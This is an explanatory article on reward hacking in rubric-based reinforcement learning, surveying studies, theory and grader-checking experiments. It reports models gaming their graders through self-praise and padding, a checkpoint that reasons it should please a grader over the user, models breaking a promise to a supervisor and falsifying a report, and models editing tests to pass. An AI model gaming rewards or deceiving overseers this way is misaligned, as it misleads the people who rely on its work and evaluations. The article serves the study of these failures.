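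The two teams used different models, tasks and rubrics, so self-praise is unlikely to be a quirk of one setup. Neither team reports how often it occurred before and after the fixes. Self-praise is one of the easiest hacks to spot, because anyone who reads the answers will see it, and the reports can't show how many less obvious hacks the teams missed. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that hacking in real runs is often subtle and may exploit several of a grader's biases at once, so its experiments plant known biases in the grader.

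### A habit that went unnoticed

Developers may also notice a problem long after it began. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. No test score fell and no training metric jumped. A single "little goblin" seemed harmless, and the habit became obvious only over several generations of models. It was still visible in early tests of GPT-5.5.

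OpenAI traced the habit of mentioning goblins partly to training for a selectable "Nerdy" personality. The reward for this style had unintentionally favored creature metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest. Training then spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the faulty reward.

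The goblins were conspicuous enough that people started counting them. If a reward had instead favored a slightly overconfident tone, there might have been no single word to count, and a developer could have struggled to tell when the change began or which reward caused it.

### Acting on beliefs about the grader

In all these cases, the policy could have picked up its habits simply because they earned more reward. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, studied whether training can also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and act on that, a tendency they call reward-seeking. This differs from reward hacking. A model might hack its reward by always skipping difficult software tests out of habit, without any belief about grading, and a reward-seeking model might behave well as long as it believes that good behavior earns reward.

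*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run. The run focused on capabilities, and all four checkpoints predate any safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The paper uses "grader" to mean any automated process that scores a model's output, including software tests, so its findings are only indirect evidence about rubric graders.

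Some of the models wrote openly about grading. In one example from the team's blog post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. The researchers chose such examples for effect, and they warn that models can act on beliefs about a grader without writing them down. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model never mentioned it.

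To measure the tendency without relying on written reasoning, the team fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another, while the other copy's documents said the reverse. The documents included users' preferences because a model trained only on the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too. If both copies tend to follow the grader, each will favor the style that its documents said the grader preferred.

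The researchers repeated this with three style choices and with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law in place of the users. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other parties, the results changed much less between checkpoints. Those results would probably have shifted too if the later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better. The rise in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

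A second experiment involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its programming task only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
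|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87% rate even before it saw any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task therefore changed its behavior little, which suggests that the model may already have been acting as if the grader did. A similar gap appeared in a test where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

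All the evidence of a trend during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The researchers also had to revise their documents and training method many times before they got reliable results.

Two other models can be compared more directly. Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in a setting where they learned to cheat by editing the tests for their code. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points, respectively.

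Højmark and colleagues worry that penalizing bad behavior may only teach a reward-seeking model more about what its grader rewards. The same could be true of the criteria that Huang, He and their teams added against self-praise. A policy might stop praising itself because it has learned that self-praise no longer raises its score, and still look for other ways to raise it.

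## Theory: why a rising score can stop tracking quality

Self-praise, compliments and stray mentions of goblins all spread because they earned reward without making answers better. Simple mathematics explains why training can favor such habits over better answers, and why answers may improve for a while before they get worse.

### Quality, bias and noise

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* models the grader's score as a sum:

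score = true quality + bias + noise

A grader's score can be written as the sum of an answer's true quality, bias and noise. Bias is the credit the grader systematically gives for features that don't improve the answer, such as length or flattery, and noise is its random error. Bias also includes the effect of any important criteria the rubric omits. In these terms, reward hacking is a rise in average bias without a rise in average true quality.

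The equation holds for any grader, because bias and noise are defined as whatever separates the score from true quality. The training algorithm receives only the total, so a tenth of a point of bias counts as much as a tenth of a point of quality. Training therefore raises whichever is easier to raise.

Noise alone does limited damage. Fresh random errors tend to cancel out, but if an error stays attached to a particular answer, training can select that answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out what happens when such errors are independent of quality. If quality and noise are both normally distributed, the part of a gain in score that is real is

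variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If quality and noise have equal variances, answers that score one point above average are, on average, only half a point better. The policy improves less than its scores suggest, but a higher score still means higher quality on average. Quality can therefore fall as scores rise only if the scores are biased or the noise breaks these assumptions.

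### What training does under a KL penalty

A standard result, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use in *Chasing the Tail*, gives the policy that best balances a high average score against a KL penalty of strength β:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to"; the new probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. If one answer scores 0.2 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7 with β = 0.2, and by a factor of 55 with a weaker penalty of β = 0.05.

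Take the burn rubric again, and suppose that 98% of the policy's answers are like answer A, which left out only when to see a doctor. They score 11/14, or 0.786, and deserve it. The other 2% follow a template. They explain when to see a doctor, but otherwise say only "Treat the burn promptly and keep it protected." The grader accepts this sentence as advice both to cool the burn under running water and to cover it with a clean dressing, so the template gets a perfect 1.0. It deserves 7/14, or 0.5, and the other half point is bias. The formula gives these results:

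| | Templated answers | Mean score | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.2 | 6% | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| β = 0.05 | 60% | 0.91 | 0.62 |

At β = 0.05, the template's lead of 0.214 multiplies its odds by about 72, from 1 in 49 to roughly 3 to 2. A developer looking only at the scores would choose this policy, which gives the worst answers of the three.

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the starting model's answers really did meet every criterion. Those answers would score 1.0, just like the template, so the formula would multiply their probability by the same factor. The template was 200 times as common at the start and would stay 200 times as common at any value of β. Exploiting the grader's bias can therefore be easier than improving quality, because the starting model produces the vague sentence far more often than a complete answer and both get the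 same score.

The formula describes an endpoint that real training may never reach. It assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to its answers and that only the penalty limits how far it moves. In practice, developers stop training after a fixed number of steps, and a habit learned on one prompt can spread to others. But longer training has much the same effect as a weaker penalty, because both let the policy move further toward high-scoring answers.

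### Why early training can be sound

In that example, quality fell from the start because the ordinary answers were all equally good, so selecting among them could not improve it. Suppose instead that 49% of the starting model's answers are like A and deserve 0.786, 49% are like B and deserve 0.5, and 2% follow the template. The grader still scores the ordinary answers correctly.

| | Templated answers | Mean score | Mean true quality |
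|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| β = 0.2 | 9% | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| β = 0.14 | 14% | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| β = 0.05 | 75% | 0.95 | 0.57 |

Quality now rises, peaks at about β = 0.14 and then drops below its starting point, while the score rises throughout.

Under the formula, weakening the penalty changes mean quality at a rate equal to the covariance of quality and score among the policy's current answers. This covariance is positive when better answers tend to score higher and negative when they tend to score lower. At first, most of the variation in scores comes from the difference between A and B, which the grader judges correctly. Once answers like B have become rare, the main remaining difference is between A and the template, and the grader wrongly scores the template higher. The same grader that judged the starting model's answers well now judges the new ones badly,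 so checking a grader's accuracy before training can't show that it will stay accurate.

The turning point also depends on how common the template is at the start. If the template made up one answer in 5,000 instead of one in 50, quality would climb to 0.78 and turn down only at about β = 0.06. A developer who read a few hundred answers before training would probably see no templated ones and so could not foresee the problem. GRPO would also need time to find the template, because it can reinforce only answers that the policy writes. With 16 answers per group, a template used 2% of the time appears in more than a quarter of groups, while one used once in 5,000 answers appears in about one group in 300.

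The formula explains why the score stops tracking quality, but predicting when this will begin requires knowing how common each exploitable habit is and how much the grader over-rewards it. Even in controlled experiments with one known bias planted in the grader, hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478.

### Curves from trained reward models

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall at OpenAI in 2022, using trained reward models instead of rubrics. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels, and then optimized GPT-3 policies against the smaller models. They could then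 track both the smaller model's score, which training pushed up, and the gold score, which training was supposed to improve.

They tried PPO and also best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks its favorite. They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed two formulas:

- best-of-n sampling: gain = d × (a − b·d)
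- reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and on the reward model. With a larger b, the gold score peaks sooner. It peaks at d = a/(2b) on the first curve and at d = exp(a/b − 1) on the second, then falls.

The researchers found the formulas by trying different curves on the data. They chose the one for best-of-n sampling using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, larger reward models had a smaller *b* and about the same *a*, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

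The KL penalty did not improve the gold score a policy could reach at a given distance. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings. They attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the policy moving away from the kinds of answers the reward model was trained on.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. The paper measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. The formula's prediction errors were half those of a quadratic curve.

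Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a policy can usefully move with a given number of comparisons. They proved that the gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, allowing the policy to move further can't raise this limit. The logarithm grows slowly, so collecting 100 times as many comparisons, from 3,000 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only about 25%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

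The proof assumes that true rewards are independent and normally distributed, so comparisons provide no information about answers outside the dataset. It also gives an upper limit on the gain, which can't be used to predict when quality will start to fall. Gao and colleagues' curves have a peak, but locating it requires knowing the constants, and small changes in them move it a lot. For reinforcement learning, doubling a/b from 2 to 4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 20.

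These results are even harder to apply to rubrics. A rubric grader has not learned from a set of comparisons made for the task, so M has no obvious counterpart, and there is usually no gold score for estimating a and b. Gao and colleagues also point out that their setup leaves out any difference between the gold model's preferences and what people want. Experiments with stronger judges and altered graders test more directly whether rubric rewards follow the same curve.

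### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

A rubric can misjudge many answers and still be useful, as long as it scores the best ones correctly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues derive this from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. They express an answer's true quality as a number between 0 and 1 and assume that the score depends only on this number. They also assume that the true quality and the scores of the starting model's answers are both spread evenly. The grader can then rank answers in the wrong order, but the overall distribution of scores stays the same.

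Under these assumptions, the policy's distance from the starting model depends only on β, however bad the grader's errors are. The policy's mean quality is

∫ q(u) · exp(u/β) du ÷ ∫ exp(u/β) du

where both integrals run from 0 to 1 and q(u) is the true quality of answers that score u. This is an average of true quality in which high-scoring answers get exponentially more weight. At β = 0.2, the top tenth of scores carries about 40% of the weight, and at β = 0.05 it carries about 86%. Errors among low-scoring answers matter little because training abandons those answers anyway.

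The researchers calculated what happens when the grader reverses the order of the best answers. The policy's win rate against the starting model may look acceptable while the policy is still close to that model, but it worsens as the policy moves further away, by an amount that depends on how many answers are reversed. According to the formula, if the grader reverses the top 10%, the win rate ends up at 90% instead of 100%. If it reverses the top half, the win rate returns to its starting value of 50%. With a grader that ranks only the top 10% correctly, the policy comes close to the best possible result once it has moved a moderate distance.

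The weakest assumption is that the score depends only on true quality. In the burn example, the template and answer B both deserve 0.5, but the template scores 1.0 and B scores 0.5, which the assumption rules out. Biases toward length or self-praise violate it too, because they give equally good answers different scores. The assumption that scores are evenly spread also excludes ties, which are common with rubrics. The general lesson still holds, because the template causes harm by reaching the top of the scale, but the exact curves apply only to graders that rank whole levels of quality in the wrong order.

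Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that a rubric should distinguish excellent answers from good ones. The starting model rarely writes excellent answers, so they took examples from stronger models. A reward model trained on these examples may learn to reward superficial features of the stronger models' style, whereas a rubric can specify the qualities that matter.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each prompt, then improved it by comparing two answers and adding or revising criteria to capture the difference. In the repeated version, GPT-4.1 compares the top two answers from a pool scored with the current rubric, revises the rubric, and repeats the process. For one medical prompt about a patient with serious symptoms, two strong answers had tied. GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring the answer to say that the patient needed urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one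 of them did.

To test the method, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. They took "good" answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and collected 16 answers per prompt from a wider set of strong models for the most diverse pool. GPT-4.1 judged the trained policies against Qwen3-8B, a more fully trained version of the same model. The researchers also tested on HealthBench and on PRBench, a benchmark with expert-written rubrics for professional questions. All figures are percentages.

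| Rubric used in training | General win rate | Health win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | PRBench finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 31.3 | 21.7 | 30.0 | 37.2 | 26.9 |
| One good pair | 33.5 | 22.4 | 29.1 | 39.1 | 26.9 |
| One great pair | 36.8 | 26.5 | 31.6 | 42.2 | 28.4 |
| Four great pairs | 38.7 | 31.4 | 33.5 | 48.9 | 29.6 |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 39.7 | 34.4 | 35.1 | 49.6 | 30.2 |

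Comparing great answers improved every result, while comparing good ones barely helped on average. Reinforcement learning with the initial rubric did not clearly beat fine-tuning the model on Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers. Fine-tuning had higher win rates on general prompts (35.9%) and health (25.8%), but did much worse on finance.

The researchers also checked how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better, counting ties as errors. On pairs of stronger answers, agreement rose from 40.3% with the initial rubric to 49.2% after four great pairs, still less than half. On weaker answers, it rose only from 66.2% to 68.9%. This supports the theory, although the match isn't exact. The diverse rubrics trained the best policies even though they agreed with GPT-4.1 less often on the stronger pairs (47.9%).

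In longer training runs, policies trained with the initial rubric or a rubric revised only once peaked early, and then their win rates and benchmark scores fell quickly. Policies trained with the diverse rubrics also declined, but much later.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and decided the win rates, and a smaller model from the same family did the grading. The researchers chose this deliberately, following Gao and colleagues, to make GPT-4.1's preferences the gold standard. The win rates therefore measure how well a rubric captures those preferences, and they would not reveal any bias that GPT-4.1 shares with the grader. The more refined rubrics also did better on the two benchmarks, which are stronger evidence because experts wrote their criteria.

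### Measuring the pressure on one trait

The burn example depends on numbers that a developer wouldn't know in advance, but a developer can measure how strongly training favors a particular habit at a given moment. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for this called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies which training pressures make a model's trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. They hope that developers will be able to find and address the pressures that cause misaligned traits, and that measurements will help settle debates that now rest mostly on qualitative arguments.

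In the two-answer version of the burn example, this pressure is easy to calculate. As the penalty weakens, the template's share grows at a rate equal to the covariance between using the template and the score:

share × (1 − share) × the template's lead in score

With a lead of 0.214, the rate is 0.004 when 2% of answers use the template and 0.054, about 13 times as high, when half do. A hack can therefore stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly, even though the grader gives it the same lead throughout.

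Biologists use a similar rule, the Price equation, to relate how a trait spreads to its covariance with reproductive success. *Value Dynamics* applies it to models whose values shift as a judge repeatedly selects among candidate answers. Two measurements from the first round predicted where a value would end up: how much the candidate answers varied and how closely the judge's preferences correlated with the value.

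Such a forecast works only for a trait that someone has thought to measure and that already varies among the answers. If one answer in 5,000 uses a template, a first-round sample will probably contain no examples, so the measured pressure will be zero. Once the template began to spread, the same measurement would clearly detect the pressure, but only if the developer knew which sentence to look for.

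## Experiments that check the grader against stronger judges

A developer who doesn't know which habit to look for can still use stronger models as reference judges to regrade the policy's answers. Mahmoud and colleagues did this throughout training, in experiments published in May 2026 by Scale AI, a data and evaluation company. With a weak training grader, a growing share of the policy's new points was undeserved. A stronger training grader largely prevented this, but the answers still seemed to get worse. When the reference judges compared answers without the rubric, they usually picked the ones the model had written before training.

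### Four runs and a panel

The researchers ran GRPO four times from the same starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, twice on medical prompts and twice on science prompts. The prompts and rubrics came from *RubricHub* (2026), a large collection with criteria written by language models. In each field, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, both from OpenAI. The two runs had the same settings and grader instructions. They also repeated the medical run with the weak grader on Qwen models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters.

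OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 served as a panel of reference judges and regraded the answers to 300 prompts as training went on.

The researchers chose the two graders by comparing candidates' verdicts with the panel's majority verdicts on the starting model's answers to 2,000 prompts. The figures are percentages of all verdicts.

| Grader | Medicine: wrongly accepted | Medicine: wrongly rejected | Science: wrongly accepted | Science: wrongly rejected |
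|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

Each judge on the panel agreed with the other two on 95% to 97% of verdicts.

### How much of the new credit was wrong

To measure whether a policy was learning to exploit its grader, the researchers took the criteria that the grader marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the one before, and calculated what share of their weight all three judges on the panel rejected. They call this the exploitation rate. If the grader newly credits three criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and all three judges reject only the one worth 5, the rate is 50%. If at least one judge agrees with the grader on a criterion, the credit counts as deserved.

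| Field | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–28% in both fields, with no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | |

Some of this is ordinary grading error, and a rough calculation can separate it out. The panel gave the starting model about 25% of the available points in medicine, so suppose that 25 of every 100 criteria were really met. With its usual error rates, GPT-4o-mini would miss about 7 of those and wrongly credit about 10 others, so about 36% of its credits would be wrong before any training. The same calculation gives 18% for GPT-OSS-120B. The weak medical grader's first figure and the strong grader's whole range are therefore close to what ordinary error would produce. The rise to 65% is well beyond that, and it is much better evidence of exploitation than any single value of the rate.

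Using a larger policy did not reduce exploitation. The 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter models scored higher with the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

Even so, the policies trained with the weak grader met more of the rubric than the starting model did. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 24.6% to 37.9% by step 250 and then slipped to 36.0% by step 450, while the grader's score kept rising. In science, it rose from 30.2% to 35.7% and then barely changed. This is decoupling, but by the panel's standard it is not reward hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' strict sense, because the policies stayed well above where they started. A developer who trained the medical policy to the end would have lost about 15% of the gain. (The researchers also propose a way to find the turning point without a panel, using the policy's own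 probabilities.)

HealthBench gives a check with physician-written rubrics and another grader, GPT-4.1. On 1,000 of its conversations, the medical policies scored as follows:

| Training step | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450, while the other policy kept nearly all of its gain.

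*MetaRubric* reports a similar result with a different policy (Qwen3-8B), different rubrics and a different panel (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro). The training score rose with either GPT-4o-mini or the newer GPT-5.4-mini as the grader, while the panel's score on separate prompts declined overall. This was worse than in the Scale AI runs, where the policy kept most of its improvement.

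### Three kinds of grader error

To find out how the graders went wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each criterion that a grader had wrongly credited, along with the grader's explanation and the panel's. GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence, without mentioning the topic, describing the requirement that the grader had failed to enforce. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into categories. Most errors were of three kinds. The invented examples below involve a user who asks what to do about a dog bite.

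| Error | Criterion | What the answer contained |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | Advises washing the wound and seeing a doctor the same day | "Wash the wound with soap and water." |
| Treating implied content as stated | States that the user may need a rabies vaccine | "Tell the doctor if the dog was a stray." |
| Matching the topic loosely | Explains that the user may need a tetanus booster if the last one was over five years ago | "Tetanus is a serious infection." |

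The first kind also includes lists that are too short, such as two symptoms when the criterion requires three. The second includes recommendations without a required reason, and the third includes answers that give a related concept instead of the one in the criterion.

The instructions should have prevented the first kind of error. They required the grader to mark a criterion as not met if any part was missing, unless the missing part was an example introduced by a phrase like "such as." The panel had the same instructions, so this exception cannot explain why it rejected so much of the credit the grader gave.

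*MetaRubric* tested more directly whether graders need to see the required content. The researchers took 1,000 answers from training in which the grader had credited a criterion, and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it while keeping the generic statements. For comparison, GPT-5.5 also made versions that kept the required content and lost the generic statements. The graders still gave credit at these rates:

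| Grader | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

For GPT-4o-mini, deleting the content that the criterion asked for made only 11 points more difference than deleting filler. The test assumes that GPT-5.5 deleted all the relevant content, and anything it missed would make the graders look worse than they are. But the paper also gives an example from ordinary grading. A patient asked how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varied by region. One criterion required the model to ask where the patient lived. The answer only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader gave it full credit.

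Comparison with human experts gives a similar result. In *ResearchQA* (2025), a benchmark of scholarly questions, GPT-4.1-mini rated 26.0% of rubric items as completely covered by the answers, while experts gave that rating to 12.3%.

### The same judges without the rubric

The strong grader applied the rubric nearly as the panel did, so the medical run that used this grader is a good test of the rubric itself. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three judges compare the final policy's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts, both with and without the rubric. Without the rubric, the judges had only general instructions to rate each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then overall. The judges saw each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for either position.

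With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. Both comparisons produced a majority winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the judges favored the trained policy with the rubric and the starting model without it. The average ratings without the rubric were:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy | Change |
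|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

By this standard, the policy got worse during training, even though it had learned from a good grader. Each of the three judges preferred the starting model on 68% to 73% of prompts.

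Training with a stronger grader still reduced the damage. In the version of the test that the researchers ran on all four policies, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and by 0.31 with the strong one. The science policy trained with the strong grader came closest to its starting model, winning 37.6% of comparisons.

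The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench prompts. The judges preferred the trained policy on 68% of decided prompts when they had the rubric, and the starting model on 57% when they didn't. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme version of the same result in *Eat Your Precision*. They trained the same starting model on the same medical rubrics, but with a newer grader, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. GPT-5.4, judging without the rubric, preferred the trained policy on just 3.1% of medical prompts. On science prompts it preferred the trained policy 38.6% of the time, close to the Scale AI result. The average medical answer grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters.

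One of their samples shows the kind of extra text the policy added. A user asked whether allergies cause coughing and whether there was a medicine for it. The policy gave a reasonable answer and signed off as Qwen. It then added a list of warning signs and signed off again, then explained seasonal allergies a second time and signed off a third time. It was listing antihistamines again when it ran out of space. In a calculus problem, the policy found the correct answer, 2π, and kept it even after adding a "verification" step whose reasoning implied that the answer should be zero.

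### Why rubrics miss faults

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify all 12,956 criteria for the 500 medical prompts. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalize faults carried 8.6%. The table shows how much of each kind the answers satisfied, according to the panel.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Starting model | Trained policy |
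|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids something specific | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Disclaimers improved most, probably because a policy can advise consulting a doctor in almost any answer. Inclusion criteria as a whole rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while fault criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

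Omissions are easier to list than mistakes because the writer of a rubric can start from a good answer. *RubricHub*'s method, as *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes it, has several language models draft criteria from a reference answer, merges the drafts, and adds criteria that distinguish excellent answers from correct ones. A good reference answer shows what to include, but not the mistakes another model might make. The burn rubric could penalize butter and ice because its writer knew about those remedies. To cover other harmful remedies, the writer would have to think of toothpaste, flour, raw egg and whatever else a model might suggest.

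Some faults have no obvious place in such a rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the examples of burying a medical decision under material nobody asked for and recommending a needless high-risk test. An answer loses no points for these faults if no criterion forbids them. Even rubric writers who set out to include faults can give them little emphasis. Gunjal and colleagues instructed their rubric-writing models to use a category for pitfalls, but it covered common omissions as well as mistakes. Conciseness belonged in the Optional category, which had the lowest weight.

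A general criterion such as "contains no incorrect statements" covers every factual error, but the grader must check every claim in the answer, which is much harder than finding one required sentence. The verdict is also yes or no, so only the first error lowers the score. Suppose this criterion is worth 4 points, and an extra sentence has a 10% chance of earning 5 points elsewhere and a 20% chance of containing an error. If the answer has no errors so far, the sentence gains 0.5 points and loses 0.8 on average, so training should discourage it. If the answer already contains an error, the sentence still gains 0.5 points on average but loses none. The starting model met only 36% of the correctness criteria by weight, so its answers often incurred the penalty even before training began.

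The answers changed as this account would predict. Their average length rose from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The researchers compared answers to the same prompt at different checkpoints, because hard prompts tend to produce both low scores and many errors, which would distort a comparison between prompts. Answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). For fault criteria, the correlation with length was zero. The share of claims that were incorrect was unrelated to the inclusion criteria, so the longer answers seem to contain more errors mostly because they make more claims, not because each claim is less reliable.

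These correlations do not establish that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline. Ryu and colleagues tested this directly by changing the balance and training again. In one run, they had a language model increase the weights of the fault criteria. In another, they added two general criteria to every rubric, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and one requiring every claim to be correct.

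| Medical rubric | Preferred to starting model | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Heavier fault criteria | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added | 4.3% | 8,457 |

Neither change had much effect, and on HealthBench the heavier weights lowered the share of wins from 7.1% to 6.3%. The share of weight on faults therefore can't be the whole explanation. The results fit better with the idea that a yes-or-no penalty stops working after the first fault, since a second fault adds no further penalty even when the penalty is quadrupled. Under GRPO, a criterion that every answer in a group fails has no effect, so no weight can help when every answer contains an error.

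### How reliable the panel is

A panel of models can be wrong, so Mahmoud and colleagues also compared their graders and judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criterion verdicts in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and failures.

| | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
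| Panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |

By the experts' standard, the strong grader was as good as the panel of judges that checked it, and the weak grader was only about 4 to 6 points worse. The comparison shows that the panel applies rubrics reasonably well, but the experts were judging answers from GPT-4 models, which nobody had trained against these graders. It therefore doesn't measure how often the panel is right about answers from a policy that has learned to sound as if it meets a criterion.

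The researchers regard the exploitation rate as a conservative estimate of what people would find, because a criterion counts only if all three judges reject it. That is reasonable if the judges make independent mistakes, but if they all read a criterion more strictly than an expert would, the rate could be too high. Their near-unanimity does little to rule this out. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying a rubric for news summaries made model judges agree more with one another but did not detectably change their agreement with human annotators. *Checking the Checkers* also cites a test of 18 judges on disputed rubric items, where balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on passes and on failures) ranged from 56% to 85%.

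Each combination of field, grader and policy size had only one training run. The published error margins account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs, so a second run might have peaked at a different step. The rise in undeserved credit is fairly secure because the repeats with larger policies and the results in *MetaRubric* support it, although *MetaRubric* also used one run per setting. Ryu and colleagues' separate experiments support the preference for the starting model, but they used the same judging instructions, so they can't rule out a problem with those instructions.

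### Whether judging without a rubric is the better standard

The "rubric-free" judges still had a standard, because their instructions defined what each rating meant for all five qualities and told them to pay special attention to factual correctness. The instructions also told them to score an answer that "lists many items but gets several wrong", the kind training had produced, lower than a shorter, fully accurate one.

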